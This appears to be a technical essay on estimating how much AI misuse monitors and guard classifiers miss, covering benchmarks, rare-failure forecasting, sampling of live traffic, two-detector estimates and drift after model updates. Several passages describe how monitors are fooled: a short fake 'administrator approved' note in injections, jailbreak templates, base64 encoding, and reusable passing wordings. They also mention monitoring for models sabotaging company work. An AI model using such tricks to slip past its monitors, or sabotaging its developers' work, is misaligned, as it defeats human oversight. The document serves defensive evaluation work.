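A classifier's detection rate on one kind of danger can be a poor predictor of its rate on another. Ray ran Llama Guard 3 on a hand-made collection of actions by AI agents and on injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads. The classifier flagged 85% of the violations in the collection but only 54% of the injections. The false positive rates were similar, at 9% and 10%, so the threshold explains little of the difference. The samples were small, with 60 actions in the collection and 35 injections, and the 95% interval for the detection rate on injections runs from 38% to 70%.

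Ray's explanation is that Llama Guard 3 learned to recognize harmful content, while an agent can break a rule with harmless-looking words. The instruction "Send the file to this address" is fine if it came from the user but dangerous if it came from a stranger's web page. The test gave the judges only the instruction, not its source. In another experiment, Ray gave judges 123 pairs of cases that differed only in the source of the instruction. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized version a higher score in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in only 15 and gave both versions the same score in the rest. A classifier therefore needs both the right information and enough ability to use it.

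Li and colleagues' medical benchmark has 110 questions in each of ten categories, including covert poisoning, drug overdose and chemical or biological weapons. They graded 901 of the 1,100 questions as high or critical risk. They ran four guard models on these and on 1,000 harmless questions from a medical exam. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in the paper. For two of the models, this gives lower recall than the percentages printed in the paper.

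| Guard model | Dangerous questions flagged | Harmless questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 96.6% | 3.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 94.9% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 46.0% | 0.2% |

OpenAI's model missed more than half of the dangerous questions but raised far fewer false alarms than Llama Guard. Because the false positive rates differ so much, the table doesn't show which model ranks questions best. If the example platform received 100,000 harmless medical questions a day, Llama Guard would flag about 7,400 of them and OpenAI's model about 200. Real patients' questions may also look more dangerous than exam questions. Llama Guard wrongly flagged questions about sedation in intensive care and symptom relief for dying patients.

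A classifier with 98.6% recall overall can still have much lower recall in one category. Llama Guard missed 15 questions, and if they were all in the same category, its recall there would be 86%. The paper doesn't break down the guard models' results by category, but it does so for chatbots, and their failures were concentrated. Grok 4.3 gave unsafe answers to 8.7% of all the questions and to 75.5% of those about chemical and biological weapons. That category accounted for about 83 of its 96 unsafe answers.

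BELLS, a benchmark from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, varies both the subject of its prompts and how they are disguised. It has 990 plain prompts, a third of them harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised versions, across 11 categories of harm. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports tests of commercial and open detection tools from early 2025, so current versions may do better. No system detected more than 80% of prompts in every category. Two tools, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the plain requests in some of the most dangerous categories, including malware and weapons of mass destruction. If the harmful plain prompts are spread evenly, each category has about 30. That is too few to prove that a classifier is good, but if it catches none of the 30, we can be 95% confident that its recall is below 10%.

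Some tools had learned to recognize familiar jailbreak templates rather than harmful requests. They flagged even a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it was in such a template, and they missed harmful questions when the template was removed. LLM Guard did well against some elaborate disguises but caught no harmful requests written in base64, a simple text encoding.

The overall BELLS score would partly hide this. It gives 25% of the weight to recall on disguised harmful prompts, 25% to recall on plain harmful prompts, and 50% to avoiding false alarms on plain harmless prompts. It leaves out disguised harmless prompts. A tool that flagged every jailbreak template and nothing else would score 75%, and a tool that never flagged anything would score 50%.

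General language models did better than the specialized tools when the researchers simply asked them whether a prompt was harmful. Voting among three of them helped, catching 94% of harmful prompts compared with 90% for the best single model. But the comparison used only about 100 prompts, so the difference is a few cases at most.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Some failures are too rare to appear in any test of practical size. If a chatbot gives one dangerous answer in ten million, a test with 10,000 questions will almost certainly find none. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each question by estimating the probability that it produces a dangerous answer. A question that the chatbot refuses every time in a short test may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a dangerous answer.

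They then forecast how high the largest of these probabilities will be among many more questions. For a question with probability p, they calculate

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above ψ falls roughly in a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

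Suppose the highest probability p of an unsafe answer is typically 1 in 10,000 among 100 questions and 1 in 1,000 among 1,000 questions. The tenfold increase in questions has multiplied −ln p by 0.75, from 9.21 to 6.91. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the highest probability will be about 0.6% among 10,000 questions and 2% among 100,000. Developers can therefore use a test in which every answer was safe to predict unsafe answers at a larger scale.

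The researchers tried this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated questions for each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword. The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method is another example of a model of typical cases that underestimates the extremes.

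In a smaller, more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and checked them for the keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also found that the combined risk can be high even when no single question is likely to produce a dangerous answer. A million questions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer, produce at least one 63% of the time.

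The method's forecast depends entirely on ten scores, so it varies with the questions in the test. The researchers checked extrapolations of up to about a thousandfold and assumed that future questions would come from the same source as the test questions. They studied the chatbot rather than a monitor. A developer could forecast a monitor's failures by counting only the dangerous answers it let through, but the researchers did not test this.

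*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts the chance of meeting at least one question above a given risk. It uses the same branch of statistics, along with a way of estimating each question's risk that takes less compute. The test used 30% of its 7,725 questions to make the forecast and the other 70% to check it, so it extrapolated to a set only a little more than twice as large. The questions were also not fully independent, because they were made by wording each of 309 original questions in 25 ways.

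### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied even rarer events. They tested methods for estimating how often each of three very small language models would choose a particular next token when given random text of a specified kind. They first ran about 4.3 billion samples to find the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

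One approach, importance sampling, tests rare inputs more often than they naturally occur, then weights the results to correct for this. If the developer draws inputs x with probability q(x) instead of their natural probability p(x), each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure. Suppose a phrase that confuses a classifier occurs in one input in a million. The developer puts it into half of 1,000 test inputs and sees 100 misses, all on inputs with the phrase. Each miss counts as 0.000001/0.5, or two millionths, so the estimated miss rate is 100 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or one in five million. Random sampling would need millions of inputs to find one such miss.

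It is hard to know which phrase to add. Wu and Hilton searched for inputs that made the target more likely, using the model's gradients, which show how changing each token would affect the output. If the search misses an important group of inputs, the estimate will usually be too low.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an example of the failure. The best version splits the model's final activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the samples. It then pairs every first part with every second part, treating the two as independent. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.

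Both approaches did better than random sampling, and importance sampling generally did best. The researchers gave each estimate q of a true probability p a penalty of p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. This suits safety work, where underestimating a risk is usually worse than overestimating it.

The results are far from a usable test of a monitor. The models had at most four layers, the event was a single token, and the researchers had an exact formula for the distribution of inputs, which nobody has for real users. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out a weakness in activation extrapolation. The method assumes that two uncorrelated parts of an activation are independent, and its estimate is biased when they aren't. A dangerous output may need both parts to be unusual at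 once, so the assumption can lead to a wrong estimate of how likely that output is.

### Why attackers break the calculation

These calculations all assume that future cases are random draws from the same source as the test cases, but an attacker chooses cases that get through. Suppose one wording in a million gets a weapons request past a classifier. A test with 3,000 random wordings has a 0.3% chance of including one that works. But an attacker who finds one can use it for every request, and the classifier's recall on that attacker's requests is then zero. If the attacker publishes the wording, many others can use it too.

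A very simple change can make judges miss many more injections. Ray added a 16-token note to each of the 35 injections. The note claimed that an administrator had already approved the action. With the threshold unchanged, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. For Gemma-2-9B, it rose from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three judges were inconclusive, and two of them, both Claude models, missed fewer injections with the note.

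Ray also proves how much such changes weaken a guarantee. Suppose a developer sets the threshold so that the classifier misses at most a share δ of ordinary violations, and an attacker's changes can raise the miss rate by at most η at any threshold. The guaranteed limit on the miss rate for a single decision is then δ + η. The developer can restore the original limit by setting the threshold for a miss rate of at most δ − η on ordinary violations, though this causes more false alarms. This requires a proven maximum for η that is smaller than δ. Testing attacks can't establish that maximum, because it only shows that η is at least as large as the largest increase found so far.

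A release test needs a separate part in which skilled people and automated programs try to defeat the classifier and change their approach each time it blocks them. Because each attempt depends on the earlier ones, 59 failed attacks don't show that the next one has less than a 5% chance of success. The developer should report how many queries and hours the testers spent, what they knew about the classifier and which kinds of danger they tested.

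Jones and colleagues note that such a search can find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use, and can miss others because it covers the wrong cases. Random sampling is better for assessing accidental dangers and users who don't adapt, while a search better shows what a determined attacker could do.

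## Estimating what a deployed monitor misses

A release test uses cases that the developer already knows to be dangerous. On live traffic, nobody knows which conversations are dangerous until someone checks, and operators mostly check what the monitor flags. Reviewers can therefore measure precision every day, but they almost never read a dangerous conversation that scored below the threshold. To estimate recall, an operator has to search the traffic that the monitor passed or find other evidence about it.

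### Why a random sample finds almost nothing

On the example platform, 20 dangerous conversations a day go unflagged among 10 million. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged conversations at random, they have about a 2% chance of seeing even one of the 20. They would have to read 500,000 to expect to find one.

Finding no dangers in a sample also proves very little. If a sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations contains none, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 in 10,000 unflagged conversations are dangerous. The monitor could still miss as many as 3,000 dangers a day. Since it catches 80 a day, its recall could be as low as 2.6%.

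Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, work out how many labels a random sample needs. With recall r, base rate π and a standard error of w, the number is about

r(1 − r) / (w²π).

The platform would need 6.4 million labels to measure a recall of 80% with a standard error of five percentage points. It would need only about 1,000 to measure the monitor's accuracy of 99.90% with a standard error of 0.1 points, because accuracy depends almost entirely on harmless conversations, which are easy to find.

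### Sampling by score

Reviewers find many more dangers if they read the conversations that came closest to being flagged. Suppose 15 of the 20 misses lie in the top-scoring 0.1% of unflagged traffic. That band contains about 10,000 conversations, and reviewers who read them all would find the 15. About one in 670 conversations in the band is dangerous, compared with one in two million below it.

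If the reviewers can't read the whole band, they can read a random part of it and weight what they find. Let aᵢ be the chance that they read conversation i, and let yᵢ be 1 if it turns out to be dangerous and 0 otherwise. The estimated number of misses is the sum, over the conversations they read, of

yᵢ / aᵢ.

If they read half of the band and find seven dangers, each counts as two, so the estimate is 14, with a standard error of about 4. This is importance sampling, which Wu and Hilton used on artificial inputs, applied to real conversations.

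The estimate covers all traffic only if every conversation has some chance of being read. Suppose the reviewers also read 10,000 random conversations each day from below the band, where the other five misses are. The estimate is then correct on average, but on 199 days out of 200 they find none of the five, and it is five too low. On the remaining day they find one, which counts as about 1,000, and the estimate is far too high.

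Sampling riskier conversations more heavily reduces the error, but only up to a point. The standard error is smallest when the chance of reading a conversation is proportional to the square root of its chance of being dangerous, so a conversation that is 100 times as likely to be dangerous should be ten times as likely to be read. With 10,000 reviews a day, this rule puts about 500 in the top band and 9,500 below it. The standard error is then 75 misses, compared with 141 for a plain random sample, but that is still larger than the true number of misses, which is 20. After 100 days, the standard error of the daily average falls to about 7.5, which is small enough to distinguish 20 misses a day from 50, but not from 25.

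Finding the most dangers and estimating how many there are require different samples. An operator with few reviewers will usually do better to read the top band, act on the dangers found there, and treat their number as a minimum for how many the monitor missed.

In practice, nobody knows the chance of danger in advance, so Marchant and Rubinstein's method starts from a rough estimate, which can come from the classifier's own scores. It draws a small batch for people to label, updates the estimate from their labels, and uses the new estimate to choose the next batch. Smaller batches let the method adapt sooner, but fewer people can label at the same time. Marchant and Rubinstein proved that the estimates converge on the true value. In six of seven tests with a fixed number of labels, the method matched or beat the alternatives.

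The method remains weak on dangerous conversations that the detector scores as plainly safe. The early batches will probably contain none of them, so the later batches won't be directed toward them. An operator can choose part of the sample using a different signal, such as a second detector's score or whether a conversation comes from an account the platform has already caught. A strong language model can also read far more conversations than people can and pass the suspicious ones to reviewers, although nobody will then see the dangerous ones it misses.

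### Estimates from two detectors

Ecologists count the fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. Two detectors allow the same calculation. Suppose detector A finds 80 dangerous conversations, detector B finds 70, and 60 of them are the same. If B's finds are a fair sample of all dangers, A's recall is about 60/70, or 86%, and the total is about

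80 × 70 / 60 = 93.

Together the detectors found 90, which leaves about three that both missed.

The platform actually has 100 dangerous conversations, so ten escaped both detectors and A's recall is 80%. Chance would typically shift the estimate by only two or three conversations. The larger error arises because A and B tend to find the same easy cases, so their lists overlap more than independent detectors' lists would. Correlated errors therefore weaken an ensemble and also make the estimate of its misses too low. If neither detector can recognize a rare danger at all, the estimate omits that danger, and more data will not correct the omission.

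Detectors with different specialities cause the opposite error. Suppose there are 50 frauds and 50 weapons requests. Detector A catches 45 of the frauds and five of the weapons requests, and detector B does the reverse. If their errors are independent within each kind, they will have about nine catches in common, and the formula will give a total of 278 instead of 100. Applying the formula to each kind separately gives the correct totals of 50 and 50.

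Reviewers have to confirm the detections on each list, or shared false alarms will count as dangers. Both detectors also have to see the same traffic. In a cascade, the second detector sees only what the first one escalated, so every danger it finds is also on the first one's list. The formula then gives the first detector a recall of 100%.

The method can be checked on a set of images with known labels. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a safety system with one detector for prompts and another for images. The company wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, and an automated grader decided, by consensus of ten judgments, which of the resulting images broke the rules. The table applies the two-detector formula to OpenAI's counts for the standard mode and for a "thinking" mode that uses reasoning and tools.

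| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image detector | 598 | 357 |
| Caught by the prompt detector | 529 | 222 |
| Caught by both | 469 | 173 |
| Estimated total | 675 | 458 |
| Missed by both, estimated | 17 | 52 |
| Missed by both, actual | 27 | 58 |

The formula estimates the image detector's recall in standard mode at 88.7%, close to the actual 87.3%, but its estimate of what both detectors missed is more than a third too low. One detector checks the prompt and the other checks the image, so their errors are probably less alike than those of two text classifiers. The "actual" figures also depend on the grader and leave out any forbidden image it failed to recognize.

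### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another detector that Anthropic runs on its models. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with one sentence of explanation. The model has already processed the conversation, so the only extra computation is for the instruction and a few words of output.

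On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. The higher rate on high-priority conversations is encouraging, since a monitor that catches 78% overall could easily catch a smaller share of them.

Both figures are measured against another classifier's labels, so neither is true recall. Suppose the stronger classifier finds 80 of the platform's 100 dangerous conversations, and self-assessment flags 78% of those, or about 62. Self-assessment may also have flagged anywhere from none to all of the 20 that the stronger classifier missed, so its true recall lies between 62% and 82%. The comparison would count any of those 20 that it flagged as false positives. At a false positive rate of 1%, the example platform would need another filter before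 people could review the flags.

Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. This is better evidence of its value than the agreement figures, because it means the earlier detectors had a blind spot that self-assessment did not fully share. It does not show how much misuse still escapes all of them.

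Self-assessment may have a blind spot that other methods lack. An attacker who convinces the model that a weapons request is legitimate research may get both an answer and a reassuring assessment, because the same model produces both. Zhang and colleagues expect the assessments to improve as the models do. Anthropic also uses self-assessment as one of several safeguards, which limits the harm if a deceived model judges its own conversation safe.

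### Planted cases and reports from people

A monitor can also miss dangers because the software around it fails. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use stopped the system from blocking contractors' conversations and from recording flags. Even if the classifier recognized a dangerous request, no reviewer would learn of it.

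An operator can detect this kind of fault quickly by planting known dangerous conversations in the live system's traffic and checking that each one produces a flag, a record and an entry in the review queue. A release test on the classifier alone would have missed the Anthropic fault, but one planted case a day in the contractors' traffic should have exposed it. Recall on planted cases is weak evidence of how well the monitor catches dangers that nobody thought to plant. The same limit applies to the cases that platforms plant to keep reviewers alert.

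Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, scan every message people sent during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, roughly 380 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Finding none in a sample of 30 is still compatible with about 30 concerning transcripts among the rest of that group. The review also couldn't find misuse that Sonnet 5 failed to flag. The scan was possible only because Anthropic had kept the raw transcripts. A platform that does the same can search old traffic again whenever it gets a better detector.

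Reports from users don't depend on the monitor's scores, so they can reveal a danger that every detector rates as safe. An operator can also check how many confirmed reports the monitor had already flagged. If people report 40 real cases of harassment and the monitor had flagged 28, its recall on reported harassment is 70%. This method works for harassment and scams because the victim has a reason to complain. But a user who gets help with a weapon from a chatbot has no reason to report it, so a lack of reports about weapons isn't evidence that the monitor catches these cases.

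### Anthropic's monitors for internal use

Anthropic also monitors its own staff's use of Claude for attempts by the model to sabotage the company's work. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that a prompted version of Claude Opus 4.5 checked at least 10% of most users' prompts in its coding tool after the fact. If the share is 10%, even a perfect classifier would have only a 10% chance of catching a single act of sabotage. If the model misbehaves in 20 prompts, each sampled independently, the classifier's chance of catching at least one is 88%. This is consistent with Anthropic's expectation that it would detect a model that attempts "a large number" of suspicious actions.

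Anthropic checked the automated graders it used in training and testing by having researchers spend tens of hours reading transcripts. The researchers chose a substantial minority of these transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that do not depend on a model's scores. They did not see many important misses by the graders. At two minutes per transcript, 30 hours would cover 900 transcripts. Even if all 900 were a random sample and none contained a miss, they would show only that misses occur in fewer than about 1 in 300 transcripts. The check is useful evidence that the graders do not fail often, but weak evidence about rare failures.

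The February report also says that Anthropic had tested parts of its monitoring but had not evaluated it from end to end. Anthropic had made only a modest effort to learn how reliably staff report bad behaviour by the model, and was not confident that it would hear about every important kind. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the internal monitoring and includes evaluations of the automated offline monitors. Such evaluations can show whether a monitor recognizes known examples of sabotage, but estimating what it misses in daily use also requires transcripts selected without relying on the monitor.

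### OpenAI's child-safety image classifier

Companies rarely publish separate results for test data and live traffic. OpenAI did so in November 2026 for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Platforms can find known images by comparing digital fingerprints, but only a classifier or a person can recognize a new one. The model card released with the tool (OpenAI, 2026) has separate sections on offline evaluation, online evaluation, tests by partners, and how the company selected the version to launch.

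The offline tests use images with known labels, so they can measure recall. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other groups. A single figure for overall recall could easily have hidden this gap. The model card also reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), and states that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video.

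The online results come from images that users uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Flagged images would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 to find the same number, raising precision from 10% to 19%.

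When nobody knows how many abusive images there are, a good way to choose between two versions of a classifier is to compare how many images each flags to find the same number of abusive ones. This comparison can't measure recall, because both versions may miss the same images. It could also hide a change in which images they find. If a new version found ten more images of one group of children and ten fewer of another, the comparison wouldn't show the loss.

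ROOST, an organization that makes free safety tools, says the card explains why precision on a held-out test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. One reason is that real traffic has a lower base rate. Real uploads may also include kinds of harmless image that the test set lacked, which would raise the false positive rate itself.

The partners' results vary for similar reasons. Reviewers at fal, a company that hosts image-generating models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures reflect different traffic and different definitions of a correct flag, so they do not show that the classifier works better for one company than for the other. A third partner, SafetyKit, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children.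 This figure measures recall only on cases that SafetyKit already knew about.

### When the language model changes

An estimate of recall can go out of date even if the monitor doesn't change. In OpenAI's image tests, the model in thinking mode turned many forbidden requests into harmless pictures, so the share of images that broke the rules fell from 22.0% to 6.7%. The two detectors together caught 96.1% of forbidden images in standard mode but only 87.5% in thinking mode, probably because the model had already removed the blatant cases and left the subtle ones. The share of images that were either harmless or caught hardly changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%, so a developer who watched only that total would have missed the drop in recall.

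An update to the model can also make a probe less reliable by changing the activations it reads. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this with classifiers that read embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They trained the classifiers to detect toxic comments, then added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments. AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8.

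Confidence stayed high because the noise put many comments on the wrong side of the boundary but no closer to it than before. An operator who watched only average confidence might have thought the classifier was slightly less certain and missed that it was broken.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how easily real updates break a classifier. Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise that caused the collapse as a shift of about one degree, but noise of the size they define, 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions, produces a shift of about 30 degrees. They also report a collapse when every embedding moves in the same direction, which is hard to explain because such a shift adds nearly the same amount to every score and should barely change the ranking. Real updates may do more or less damage than the simulated noise, and a developer can find out only by testing the old classifier on the new model.

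The number of flags is no better as a warning sign. The example platform's monitor raises about 10,080 flags a day, of which 80 are correct. If its recall fell to zero and its false positive rate stayed the same, the total would fall by only 80, which is less than the day-today variation of about 100 expected from chance alone. Sandoval and Topcu make the same point about a classifier's block rate, which does not change when the classifier misses new kinds of harm.

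Their wrapper instead uses probes to look for signs of error in the classifier's internal state. After an alarm, the developer labels new examples and retrains the probes. The system accepts the new probes only if recall and the rate of wrongly blocked items stay within set limits on examples not used in the retraining. This repaired 79 of 100 simulated changes with a small labelling budget, and 87 when only the supply of data limited the labelling. The rest required retraining the classifier itself.

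### What to recheck after an update

Before a new language model is deployed, the operator should run the monitor on a large sample of ordinary traffic processed by that model and reset the threshold to give the intended false positive rate. The operator should then rerun the monitor on the stored dangerous cases for each kind of danger. If the monitor reads the model's replies, the new model has to answer the stored requests first, because its replies may be harmless where the old model's were harmful, or harmful in a less obvious way. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining such classifiers at every update and keeping a labelled set for checking them.

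Running the old and new versions side by side on the same conversations reduces the reading needed to detect changes in recall. If each version flags 10,000 conversations and 9,000 of them are the same, reviewers need to read only the 2,000 on which the versions disagree. If they find 12 dangers that only the old version flagged and five that only the new one did, the new version catches seven fewer dangers overall, and the 12 it misses may all be of one kind. Reading the disagreements cannot find dangers that both versions miss, so the random and score-weighted samples are still needed.

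The sampling plan also needs updating when the model changes. A new model can shift the scores, so the band just below the threshold may no longer contain the most likely misses. The operator should restart the two-detector estimate, because the earlier overlap counts came from detectors that have since changed. With self-assessment, updating the language model also replaces the detector. Comparing the old and new models' assessments of the same stored conversations would show whether the new model is more lenient. Finally, planting a few cases on every route into the system, including those that staff and contractors use, will show whether its flags still reach a reviewer.
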